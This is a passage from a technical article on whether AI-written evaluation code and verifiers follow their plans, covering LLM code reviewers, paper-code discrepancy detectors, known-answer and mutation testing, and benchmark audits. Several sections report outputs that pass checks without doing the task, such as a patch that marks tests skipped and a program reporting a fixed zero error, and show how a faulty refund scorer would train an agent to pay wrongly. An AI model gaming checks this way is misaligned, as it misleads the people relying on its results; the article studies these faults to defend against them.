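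In 48.2% of the 4,190 wrongful rejections for which the models gave reasons, they alleged an error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would go wrong. In another 14.1%, they invented a requirement. When they correctly rejected a HumanEval program, the models nearly always described the bug's symptom correctly but identified the right type of bug only 44% to 65% of the time, so an engineer who followed the explanation might repair the wrong thing.

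This suggests asking a reviewer of evaluation code for evidence of a mismatch instead of a repair. Each reported mismatch should come with the line of the plan, the line of code, and a run that would get different scores under the plan and the code. Jin and Chen recommend much the same for ordinary code. They also removed over half of the false rejections by running each proposed fix alongside the original program.

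The models in both studies are old. GPT-4o came out in spring 2024, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in autumn 2025. The rates also vary between studies and between runs. With the yes-or-no prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 one. Within the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36.0% of correct programs in one run of the longest prompt and 46.0% in another. The results are good evidence that asking a reviewer for an explanation and a fix can bias it towards finding fault, but they don't show how strong that bias is in current models.

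The 2025 study also tested a claim-by-claim prompt, which told the model to list the requirement's obligations and mark each as satisfied or not. In seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, models recognized correct programs more often with this prompt than with the yes-or-no question. GPT-4o's recognition rate rose from 52.4% to 72.0% on HumanEval but fell from 63.7% to 48.3% on MBPP, another set of short exercises. Since Jin and Chen used no faulty programs in this test, the improvement could mean that the models judged better or just that they were more likely to approve any program.

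### Papers compared with their code

Short exercises are much easier to read than a whole evaluation program. The best evidence on longer code comes from comparing code with scientific papers. A paper is an imperfect stand-in for an evaluation plan, partly because it leaves out many details, but the reviewer's task is similar.

For *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code from reports by people who had tried to use or reproduce the code. They also had GPT-5 create 543 more by editing code. One example is a mistake in evaluation code, where the paper defines a confidence score as the average correctness of several sampled answers but the code returns the maximum. If one answer in ten is right, the paper's formula gives 0.1 and the code gives 1. The code also calculates the average but doesn't use it for the score.

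The 22 models in the study each received a paper and its code and had to list the discrepancies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini had the highest recall on the real discrepancies, at 46.7%. That figure may be too high because of how the discrepancies were selected. People picked 124 candidates by hand, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then checked whether each was really there, and people reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed. Real discrepancies that neither model could confirm would therefore have been excluded.

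To measure precision, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked three models' findings on 20 papers by hand. Adding the confirmed findings to those already in the dataset gave 129 discrepancies. Most of what GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported was real, but they missed about half of the discrepancies in this larger set. GPT-5 had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 51.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 94.6% and 41.1%.

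That looks like the opposite of the over-correction in the two studies by Jin and Chen. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the material probably matters too. The 20 papers had more than six known discrepancies each, so a model that reported something suspicious had a good chance of being right. In the studies of short exercises, half or all of the programs were correct. Precision depends on how common mismatches are, so a reviewer that is 90% precise on code with many mismatches could raise mostly false alarms on code with few.

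The type and position of a discrepancy also affected recall. Across the full dataset, GPT-5 found 70.1% of the steps that a paper describes and the code omits, but only 51.6% of the important code steps missing from the paper. Its recall was 77.5% when all the relevant code came within the first 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of the prompt and 50.7% when some of it came after 131,000. Generated evaluation code is usually short enough to avoid the largest drop in recall, since even plan-then-code's programs averaged about 1,900 lines. The low recall for undocumented steps is more worrying, because unplanned metrics are also code steps missing from the written description.

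Liu and colleagues designed Dude to catch more of these undocumented steps. One agent extracts claims from the paper, and another looks for each claim in the code. If the second agent has read more into a claim than the paper states, the two go through up to two rounds of clarification. Another agent then searches the code for notable behaviour that the claims don't cover, and a further agent discards anything too trivial for a paper to mention. These are the results on the 92 real discrepancies, with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model:

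| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One agent told to search in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Separate agents, without clarification or filtering | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Searching in both directions found more discrepancies but also produced more false alarms, and the clarification and filtering steps removed most of the false alarms. With GPT-5.5, Dude reached 82.6% recall and 96.2% precision, compared with 64.1% and 93.7% for a single agent. So the procedure mattered more than the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Dude's instructions use the dataset's six categories of discrepancy, which may have helped, but 45 of its 48 findings on 20 recent papers from outside the dataset were also valid. The precision figures for the 92 discrepancies leave out valid findings that the dataset doesn't list, so they aren't directly comparable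 with the 88.0% and 94.6% above.

In one of Dude's remaining false alarms, it treated a demonstration notebook that ran a single trial as the official experiment. In one miss, the code restricted some values to the range from 0 to 1, while the paper put no limit on them. The agents would have had to infer this limit from the function that the code applied, because no line of the code stated it in words.

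A third dataset, BioCon, covers 48 bioinformatics projects. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?*, started with 1,130 pairs in which three experts agreed that a function implements a sentence from the project's paper. They then paired the same sentences with other functions to make 5,650 inconsistent pairs. Most of these are easier to recognise than mismatches that arise in practice, because the wrong function often has nothing to do with the sentence.

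They trained several small models to classify the pairs. The best had an accuracy of 89.5% on five unseen projects, but a model that called every pair inconsistent would have scored 83.3%. Its published macro-F1 of 0.774 and Matthews correlation of 0.575 imply that it identified about 98% of the inconsistent pairs, with a precision of about 90%, but recognised only about half of the consistent ones. A reviewer with these error rates would wrongly flag about half of the correctly implemented claims in a plan.

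Xu and colleagues also applied their method to 44 recently published projects and estimated that on average 22.4% of the sentences about methods had no matching code. When they checked ten projects by hand, the method was right about 78.6% of the time, so its error rate (about 21.4%) was nearly as large as the rate it was used to estimate. Some errors arose because the method examined only complete functions. In one project, the code for a confusion matrix (a table of right and wrong predictions) was written directly into a script, as evaluation code often is, so the method reported it as missing.

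### Describing the code without seeing the plan

A reviewer who has just read the plan knows what the code is supposed to do, and may read that behaviour into the code even if it isn't there. Back-translation avoids this by separating the two readings. One model is given only the code and describes what it measures. Another model, or a person, then compares that description with the plan. For the refund scorer, a good description would be "gives 1 if the final reply contains both 'refund' and 'eligible', and 0 otherwise". The mismatch is easy to see if the plan requires a judgement based on the trace.

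Two early systems used the idea in other settings. Clover, a 2023 system from researchers at Stanford and VMware, checks whether a program, its plain-language description and its formal annotations agree, partly by regenerating one from another and comparing the results. AutoIF, a 2024 method from Alibaba's Qwen team, is closer to evaluation code. It generates instructions, such as a limit on the length of an answer, and small Python functions that check whether an answer complies. A model then translates each function back into an instruction, and the method discards the pair if the new instruction contradicts the original. This filter could still pass a function that checks only half of an instruction, because leaving out a requirement doesn't contradict it.

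The drift scorer in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, described earlier, is a more recent version of blind description for ordinary code changes. The model that lists what a change does never sees the author's summary. Jin and Chen tested a related prompt in 2025 that asked a model to summarise the requirement, describe what the code does, and compare the two point by point. GPT-4o recognised 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs with this prompt, compared with 52.4% with the yes-or-no question. Recognition improved in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, stayed the same in one and fell in one. But the description wasn't blind, because the same model read both texts, and this test too had no faulty programs.

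A model's description of the code may not be blind to the plan even when the plan is left out of the prompt. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper and supplied only the code, their eight best models still found 20.8% of the real discrepancies on average, compared with 39.9% when they had both. The models could learn what the paper described from the project's documentation, or remember the paper from training. Evaluation code contains similar clues. If the refund scorer stores its result under "eligibility confirmed before payment", a model may repeat that phrase as its description, and comparing the description with the plan will show no difference. Removing comments and replacing informative names before the model reads the code should help.

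A description also leaves things out. The describer might write that the code accepts refunds "within 30 days" without specifying whether day 30 counts, or that the code "checks the order before paying" when it only checks that both steps occurred. The more detail the describer includes, the more the comparison becomes another line-by-line review, with the same risk of false alarms.

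## Can the mismatch be found by running the evaluation code?

A description of the refund code might not mention whether a purchase made exactly 30 days ago is eligible, but running the code on such a purchase shows how the code treats it. This is called known-answer testing. An engineer picks an output, works out from the plan what score it should get, and compares that with the score from the code. The engineer doesn't have to understand the code, but the test can find a mismatch only if the mismatch changes the score of one of the chosen outputs.

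Nobody appears to have measured how well running the evaluation code reveals departures from a written evaluation plan. The closest studies compare checks with task instructions, specifications or human grades.

### Four cases for an itinerary metric

Suppose that the plan for an invented trip planner has a metric called feasibility. A reply scores 1 if it contains an itinerary and every place is open when the traveller is due there, and 0 otherwise. An LLM judge decides, using the opening hours in the trace. The coding agent writes this instead:

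```
verbs = ["visit", "explore", "walk", "eat", "book"]
text = reply.lower()
score = 1 if sum(verb in text for verb in verbs) >= 3 else 0
```

In the invented town, the museum closes on Mondays and everything else is open all week.

| Case | Reply | Score under the plan | Score from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known good | "On Monday, visit the castle at 10, eat at the fish market and walk round the harbour." | 1 | 1 |
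| Known bad | "Sorry, I couldn't find anything to do on Monday." | 0 | 0 |
| Valid, in an unexpected form | "Monday: 10:00 castle; 13:00 fish market; 15:00 harbour." | 1 | 0 |
| Differs from the good case only in an opening time | "On Monday, visit the museum at 10, eat at the fish market and walk round the harbour." | 0 | 1 |

The first two cases don't expose the keyword heuristic. An apology would score badly as an itinerary by any measure, including a count of verbs. The heuristic wrongly rejects the timetable and wrongly accepts the museum trip, so those two cases do expose it.

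It is still worth running the code on a known good case first. In the study by Yin and colleagues, about a third of GPT-6 Astra's verifiers rejected every solution, and testing each of these verifiers on a single valid solution would have shown that it was faulty.

The museum trip works as a test because it differs from the castle trip only in the property the metric measures. A program that ignores opening hours will give both trips the same score, and one of them must be wrong. The museum trip is also the only one of the four cases that tests which evidence the scorer uses. An LLM judge that received the reply without the trace could score the other three correctly, but it would have to guess whether the museum opens on Mondays.

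Pairs can also reveal a metric that nobody planned. If an engineer changes only the response time recorded in a trace, the total score should stay the same. If it changes, the code includes response time in the score. Models reading code often miss this kind of addition. The test has to run the main program and check its final output, because a test that calls the feasibility function directly could pass even if the main program never uses that function.

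### Where to get more cases

Yin and colleagues built hidden test solutions that suggest several ways to vary a known good output. The output should stay valid if an engineer changes only its presentation or reaches the same result another way. It should become invalid if the engineer leaves out a required part, alters one important value or adds an unwanted side effect.

Tests can easily miss variants of a valid output. For a DNA-analysis task, Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a verifier that treated an omitted optional argument as empty, although the tool's documentation gave it a default value. Every valid solution in the model's own tests specified the argument, so the tests did not expose the error.

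Testing a verifier on invalid solutions can also mislead, because it may reject them for the wrong reason. The Django verifier described earlier rejected any repair that edited a file named `__init__.py`. It would therefore correctly reject a broken repair to such a file, even if it could not recognise that the repair was broken. Creating the invalid solutions by changing one thing at a time in a valid solution avoids this, provided that the verifier accepts the valid solution.

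Comparing two versions of a verifier can show which outputs to label first. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short programs, and paired each with a stricter version. The faulty verifiers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the incorrect outputs, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray designed the test outputs around those faults, so the rates don't indicate how common such faults are. But the cases where the two versions disagreed pointed directly to the missing checks.

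Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 incorrect ones. Those ten contained the right number but did not mark it as the final answer, so accepting them was an error only if the specification requires a marked answer. Another, jsonschema, rejected all 80 incorrect tool calls because it failed to parse any of them. The set contained no correct calls, so this looked like a perfect result. A single correct call in the same format would probably have revealed the problem.

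### Pairs for LLM judges

Pairs are also useful when the code does call an LLM judge as planned. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) inverts the meaning of some outputs, which should flip the judge's verdict, and only reformats, paraphrases or changes the length of others, which should leave it unchanged.

*MAWILE* (2026) measures how a judge's verdict changes when it receives the same item again, an item with the same meaning in a different form, or a worse output. In one setting, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its verdict on 2.3% of repeated items and 6.0% of items with the same meaning in a different form. When the researchers made an output worse, the judgement moved in the expected direction only 62.9% of the time.

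A failed pair is weaker evidence of drift when an LLM judge does the scoring, because the code may follow the plan and send the judge the right material, and the judge may still make a mistake. To distinguish drift from judge error, an engineer can repeat each case several times and read the prompt the judge received.

### The six checks of Verifier4Verifier

Test cases can have wrong labels, and official verifiers can have bugs. Verifier4Verifier, the audit with which Yin and colleagues screened their benchmark for both, has six checks:

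1. **Replay:** run the verifier on every case and compare its verdict with the label that the case received when someone built it. If they disagree, the task's requirements decide which is wrong.
2. **Repeatability:** run the verifier again from the same starting state. The verdict must not change.
3. **Provenance:** link every recorded verdict to the exact case and verifier version that produced it, so that nobody mistakes an old result for a current one.
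4. **Input-label consistency:** make sure that no two cases in a task give the verifier identical information but have opposite labels.
5. **Trivial baselines:** try a verifier that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. The cases must expose all three.
6. **Mutation testing:** alter one check in the verifier. At least one case must then get a different verdict.

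The fourth check would show that the invented refund scorer needs the trace, because two runs with opposite labels can end with the same message to the customer. The four itinerary cases satisfy the fifth check. The apology exposes a scorer that accepts everything, the castle trip exposes one that rejects everything, and the timetable exposes one that accepts only the castle trip's exact text.

The audit led Yin and colleagues to exclude 45 of their 267 initial tasks. In 35 of these, all from Terminal-Bench, the program that reads test results counted skipped tests as passes, so a solution could get credit for tests that never ran. The other ten were:

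- five function-call tasks whose answer keys contradicted the rules on default arguments;
- three software tasks in which the parser misread the test output and an empty test report got full credit;
- a web-security task whose verifier treated a browser crash or timeout as a sign that the page was safe;
- a task whose verifier gave opposite verdicts on repeated runs of the same solution.

Most of these faults turned a missing result into a pass, but in the refund code with the wrong field name, it became a 0. It is therefore useful to test any evaluation on a case where the evidence is missing and the plan states what should happen.

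On the remaining 222 tasks, the verifiers agreed with the labels on all 4,993 cases. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because the person who built the case may have misread the task and the verifier may contain the same error.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures whether a set of test cases would catch a fault. A tester makes a small change to a program, such as replacing ≤ with ≥, and reruns the tests. The altered program is called a mutant. A test that fails on the mutant "kills" it, and a mutant that "survives" every test points to a gap in the tests (*An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, 2025).

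Suppose an engineer deletes the opening-hours check from a correct feasibility scorer. The altered scorer gives 1 to any itinerary and 0 to anything else. It still scores the castle trip, the apology and the timetable correctly, so those three cases don't reveal the deletion. The museum trip does, because it fails the opening-hours check and should score 0, but the altered scorer gives it 1.

Yin and colleagues tested 1,410 altered verifiers, with between two and eleven alterations per task. They defined the alterations by hand, such as removing a required check or making a condition always true. An alteration counted as detected only if the original and altered verifiers returned valid but different verdicts on the same case, so a crash didn't count. They report detecting every alteration with their cases.

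Deleting one check may change no verdicts if an overlapping check still rejects the same solutions. This can happen when a verifier checks both the total number of function calls and the number of calls to each function. For some function-call tasks, the researchers therefore disabled the overlapping check in both versions of the verifier before comparing them.

Mutation testing can only alter checks that exist. The verb counter has no check for opening hours, so there is none to delete. An engineer could raise its threshold from three verbs to four, see the castle trip's score change from 1 to 0, and conclude that the tests were working well. The result would show that the test cases can detect a change in the code, but the code would still measure the wrong thing.

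To test whether evaluation code follows its plan, it makes more sense to start from the plan and alter an output so that it violates one planned requirement at a time. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) does something similar for computer tasks that span several applications. It alters a value at one step and calls the change "silent" if no later check fails.

The same paper warns that a verifier can accept outputs that agree with one another but are all wrong if it takes its expected values from the run under test. Its method therefore fixes those values in advance, using a correct run.

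### NIST's pilot on AI-written tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is running a pilot that scores unit tests written by AI. Under the plan it published in July 2025 (NIST, 2025), a system receives a plain-language specification of some short Python code and writes tests for it. The tests then run on three programs: a correct one, one with a small inserted error, and one that fails to check for invalid types or values. Of the 50 specifications, 40 each describe a single method of at most 15 lines.

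NIST calculates five scores:

- the share of problems with correct tests, meaning tests that run without errors on the correct program;
- the share with correct tests that also catch the inserted error;
- the share with correct tests that catch the faults in both incorrect programs;
- the share that do all of this and also execute every line of the correct program;
- the average share of lines that correct tests execute.

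Tests can execute every line of a program and still miss a fault. In NIST's example, a function should add two whole numbers, but the faulty version returns *x* + 2*y*. One test could check that 2 and 0 add up to 2, and another that text input raises an error. Together they execute every line of the correct program, but they miss the fault because doubling 0 doesn't change the sum.

According to NIST's *GenAI* schedule, an online scoreboard was due to show preliminary scores for the first round on 26 September 2025 and for the second on 13 March 2026. The publications featured on NIST's main programme page cover only an earlier text-generation pilot, so for now the code pilot's design is more informative than its results.

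The second round also changed the specifications, because some were ambiguous about edge cases. If a specification is ambiguous, a test can fail on the correct program just because the test writer chose another reasonable reading. Known-answer tests of evaluation code have the same problem if the plan doesn't determine the score.

### When independent solutions agree

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, the September 2026 study of software revival, found some of its 28 verifier defects by looking for failed solutions that agreed with one another. In one case, three models computed identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference answer, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined.

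This signal needs no new runs, and it led to three investigations. It doesn't prove that the reference is wrong, since models can share a mistake. In one case four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that produced the reference had repaired a self-crossing polygon before measuring its area, while the grading code had measured the polygon without repairing it.

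A reference answer is especially risky if nobody has checked it independently. When a reference program supplies the right answers, running that program through the verifier compares it with itself, so the two always agree. One error in an industrial-control task went undetected this way, even though it contradicted a worked example in the specification. The researchers noticed it only when three models produced identical logs, all one step earlier than the reference. They recommend including a test with answers worked out by hand. Similarly, an evaluation plan could include a few example outputs with their scores before anyone writes code.

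The study also tried solving each case by the method its specification prescribed. Four of the verifiers' error tolerances were too tight for those methods to meet. This is another test with a known good case, and importantly, its output comes from following the specification and not from the program that set the threshold.

Running the code on a known bad case could have caught both of the study's false acceptances. One rule gave full marks for passing at least 90% of checks. There were 13 circuit designs, so 12 correct ones (92%) were enough for full marks, and a design with a proven error didn't affect the mark.

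The other false acceptance was in a fluid-dynamics task. A 134-line program evaluated formulas printed in the specification instead of running a simulation, and it reported a fixed value of zero for one error measure. After the researchers corrected the name of one output, the program passed every check. The verifier accepted the reported zero instead of recalculating the error from the program's results.

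Engineers could also check evaluation code for agreement by having several models write it from the same plan and running every version on the same traces. They could then look for a mismatch wherever the results differ. Agreement would be only weak evidence that the code matches the plan, because the models might all have chosen the same keyword heuristic.

### Revising verifiers from labelled errors

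Labelled cases can also help repair a verifier. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with model outputs that a benchmark's own evaluator has labelled right or wrong. A language model writes several small sets of Python checks. A model prompted as a "critic" then examines examples of a set's false acceptances and false rejections, and a model prompted as a "modifier" uses the criticism to write up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the method picks the set with the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 100 as perfect), preferring smaller sets when scores are close. The final sets contain one to six checks.

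GPT-5.4 had the largest gain, 55.0 points, on a benchmark of complex function calls. The table compares it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same benchmark, first on the outputs that guided the revisions and then on outputs from a different model.

| Model writing the checks | F1 on the original outputs | F1 on another model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 → 96.4 | 23.7 → 74.3 |

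GPT-5.4's gain disappeared on the new outputs, while Gemini's remained. Over all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the average gain was 25.4 points on the original outputs and 17.7 on the new ones. The 25.4-point figure is probably too high, because the same labels were used to guide the revisions and to compute the final score. Anyone who revises evaluation code this way should set aside some labelled cases for a final test.

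The revisions also changed what the verifiers checked. Many checks in the first versions tested whether some required content was present, much as a keyword heuristic does. The revised versions had fewer of these and more checks of consistency and meaning, although format checks remained the most common kind.

AutoPyVerifier fits code to labels without using a plan. If the labels come from somewhere other than the plan, the method could change a program that follows its plan into one that doesn't.

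### Who decides the correct scores?

A coding agent that writes both the evaluation code and the expected scores may make the same mistake in both, as in half of the 16 faulty verifiers described earlier. Using another model helps only if it doesn't share the misunderstanding, so at least some of the expected scores should come from people.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) tested EvalGen, a tool that uses human grades to choose between generated checks. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and writes several candidate checks for each, either as Python functions or as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades some outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the candidate for each criterion that best matches the grades.

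The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chose its own criteria. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's caught 49%, while both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. One of SPADE's checks searched for negative phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", whereas EvalGen used an LLM judge for the same criterion. On summaries of medical conversations, each system caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. EvalGen needed only 16 graded outputs per task, but people had also chosen its criteria, so its better result on product descriptions can't be attributed to the grades alone.

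Nine practitioners then used EvalGen on a task of extracting well-known names from tweets. Some changed their criteria as they graded. Two of them at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and argue that people can't settle their criteria completely before they have seen outputs.

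Criteria drift can lead to plan-code drift. If a grader adopts a new standard and nobody updates the plan, an engineer who adjusts the code to match the new grades will move it away from the plan. Someone should amend the plan first and then relabel the older cases.

More grades don't help if every candidate check is based on the same misreading of the criterion. The participants all had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the tool to ignore "#Nike" entirely, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got code that searched for the # character, which matched the second person's grades but not the first's. The grades could only be used to pick among the candidates, and none of those did what the first person meant. The study is small and GPT-4 is now old, but a better model would still have to guess at a preference that nobody had written down.

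EvalGen's single good-or-bad grade also covers all criteria, and several participants wanted to grade each criterion separately. Separate grades are more useful for finding drift, since a bad grade for a whole itinerary doesn't show which metric should have scored it low.

### How many cases are enough?

If a scorer is wrong on a share *p* of outputs, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

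*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 cases, this gives 9.5%, so an engineer who finds no errors in them can't rule out an error rate of nearly one in ten. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 cases without an error, and a rate above 1% takes 299.

False acceptances and false rejections need separate calculations. If 15 of the 30 cases are good outputs and 15 are bad, a perfect result is consistent with a true error rate of up to 18% for each kind of output.

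The formula also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the outputs the code will score. Thirty rewordings of the castle trip would be closer to one case than to thirty. The formula doesn't apply to hand-picked pairs either, but they can find rare faults with far fewer cases. Suppose only 2% of real itineraries include a place that is closed. Thirty random itineraries would then contain no such case about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰), whereas the museum trip exposes the fault immediately. But someone has to think of testing a museum that closes on Mondays, so a random sample is still needed to find faults that nobody has thought of.

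## What does this mean for benchmarks and training environments built automatically?

An engineer can check one generated evaluation with a few known answers. But an automatically built benchmark or training environment can contain hundreds of verifiers, and in training, their verdicts determine what a model learns. Few teams will read that much code, so most of the checking has to be automatic too.

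### How BenchMeUp checks its own work

*BenchMeUp*, a framework that Islem Bouzenia and Michael Pradel presented in October 2026, builds benchmarks for software engineering. A researcher writes a specification of the task, what each item contains, where to find items and what counts as a correct result. Language models do most of the remaining work, with a check after each step.

| Step | What the models produce | Check |
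|---|---|---|
| Search rules | Criteria for finding and selecting items | A second model compares the rules with the specification |
| Construction plan | Stages, files, commands and expected outcomes | A second model compares the plan with the specification and rules |
| Candidates | Records of possible items, such as bug fixes | A script confirms that each one exists |
| Scripts | Programs that set up, build and test each item | The framework reruns them in a fresh container and compares the results with the plan |
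| Package | Common commands for using every item | The framework reruns the commands in another fresh container |

A fresh container is a new, isolated software environment with nothing left over from the agent's work.

One of the study's specifications requires real bugs in Java projects that are "popular" and "actively maintained". The generated rules define these terms as at least 100 stars on GitHub and some activity in the last 12 months. All the search agents then use the same thresholds, and the researcher can read them and object. If the second model keeps rejecting the rules or the plan, the framework returns the problem to the researcher. Bouzenia and Pradel revised their own specifications up to six times in response to such feedback.

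For each bug, the plan requires a test that fails on the buggy program, passes on the fixed one and fails again once the fix is removed. The scripts must also accept the developer's fix and reject an empty fix. These are known-answer tests whose expected answers come from the written plan.

### What the reruns caught and missed

Bouzenia and Pradel asked for 50 items for each of four tasks: repairing bugs, reproducing reported issues, tuning a compiler and fixing warnings from a code-analysis tool. They gave the same specifications to Codex, running on deepseek-v4-flash, the model that wrote BenchMeUp's scripts. For each criterion, the table counts the items across all four tasks that met it and every criterion above it.

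| Criterion | BenchMeUp | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 198 | 200 |
| Comes from a real source | 197 | 194 |
| Meets the specification's conditions | 188 | 161 |
| Is not a duplicate | 188 | 121 |
| Has all the required files | 188 | 91 |
| Builds | 188 | 30 |
| Has commands that run | 186 | 14 |
| Produces the expected outcome | 180 | 10 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reruns. BenchMeUp also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, for the search, the rules and the plan, and it cost $0.79 per item, compared with $0.07 for Codex. But BenchMeUp cost less per valid item, at about $0.87 compared with $1.40 for Codex.

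Nine of BenchMeUp's 18 invalid items broke a condition in the specification. Six of the nine were issue reproduction items, most of them from projects with fewer than the required 20 merged pull requests (accepted code changes). Rerunning the scripts can't catch this kind of error, because they work just as well on an ineligible project.

Reruns exposed a fault in 108 of the 198 items (55%), which the agents then repaired. This percentage is not the rate at which code departed from its plan. Of the 170 failed reruns, 82 happened because a build relied on something left in the agent's container, and 47 because test scripts failed in the new environment. The percentage also leaves out the 134 candidates that the agents dropped.

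Bouzenia and Pradel then inspected 40 items by hand. In six of them, the combined check, a single command that decides whether a submission is correct, missed special cases. One such check accepted a patch that marked the test as skipped, because a skipped test doesn't fail. The output of the separate command for running tests correctly showed that no test had run. The bug-repair plan's known answers are the developer's fix and an empty patch. Neither involves skipped tests, so rerunning the check on them could not reveal the error. If the 40 items are representative, between about 7% and 29% of the combined checks have faults like these.

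The paper cautions that reruns measure reproducibility and consistency with the plan, "not faithful representation of the task". If the plan misreads the specification, every item can share that misreading and still pass its reruns. The second model's approval doesn't show that the criteria are right either. Three of the 40 inspected items weren't valid examples of their task. In two, the agent had written its own description of the problem instead of using the original report, and in the third, the test exercised code unrelated to the reported issue. Bouzenia and Pradel recommend that researchers inspect a sample of items before they use a generated benchmark.

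### How defects changed published scores

The best before-and-after figures come from benchmarks that people built. ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build data pipelines, which extract data from several sources, load it into a warehouse and transform it into tables. Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, ran an agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on it, and the agent got 46 of the 203 tables right (22.7%). They then had Claude Opus 4.5 investigate every mismatched column in 81 failed tasks, and a data engineer reviewed the diagnoses. The benchmark was at fault for 218 of the 660 mismatched columns:

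- for 156, the evaluation rejected an answer equivalent to the reference;
- for 32, the column's description was ambiguous;
- for 30, no reasonable query could produce the reference values.

One task asked for each country's "GNP growth rate". The agent gave 0.0441 for Aruba, while the reference answer was 4.41, the same rate as a percentage. All 178 values differed by a factor of exactly 100, and the evaluation script marked every one wrong. The benchmark had no separate evaluation plan, so this example compares evaluation code with a task description.

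With a corrected script, the same agent and model got 61 tables right instead of 46. Removing the 30 unreliable columns as well raised the total to 66 (32.5%). A second agent with the same model rose from 41 to 66, so the two agents tied instead of being five tables apart.

Zanoli and colleagues report that 82.7% of the 81 failed tasks had at least one defect on the benchmark's side. The agent had also made mistakes in most of those tasks, and only 12 failed purely because of the benchmark. The audit looked only at failures, so its corrections could only raise scores. In a separate check, three engineers labelled 15 columns that the script had accepted and found no errors, which is still compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 18%.

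The faulty reference values were human errors. *ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) describes three to five hours of manual work on each pipeline, including writing and testing the reference queries. Even so, one reference answer for posts by "the most influential user" counted only users with a reputation of exactly 995, who ranked about 306th. Three data engineers independently wrote new queries for the 30 unreliable columns, and pairs of them agreed on average on only 57.8% of the columns. Zanoli and colleagues therefore removed these columns instead of correcting them. It is less clear who wrote the comparison script.

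OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes similar defects in a set of 500 software repair tasks, although three experts had reviewed each task before its release. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and some of the unaudited tasks may also be flawed.

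In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. In one case, a developer's change fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the task description included only one.

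Human developers wrote these tests to check their own changes. The mismatch arose when someone paired the tests with a task description they weren't written for. A generated benchmark that collects tests from past code changes, as BenchMeUp does for some tasks, can have the same problem even if every generated line is correct.

Overly strict tests can also favour a model that has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

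OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Human reviewers judged lenient tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, to be the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for OpenAI's agent-based review. Agents used to audit a generated benchmark may therefore miss some lenient tests.

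### When verifiers supply training rewards

A wrong verdict in a benchmark distorts a score. In training, it can also change the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a verifier usually gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO, a widely used method, then calculates an advantage for each answer *i*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

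Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a team trains the invented shop's agent with the two-line refund scorer. A customer asks for a refund on a 90-day-old order, and the agent tries four responses. In one, it pays immediately and writes that the customer was "eligible" for the "refund". In the other three, it checks the policy and politely refuses, but each reply lacks at least one of those two words. The payment gets a reward of 1 and each correct refusal gets 0. The advantages are then about 1.73 for the payment and −0.58 for each refusal, so training would teach the agent to pay.

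If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Verifiers that reject every answer, like many of those in VerifierBench, would therefore waste training problems without training the model toward wrong answers.

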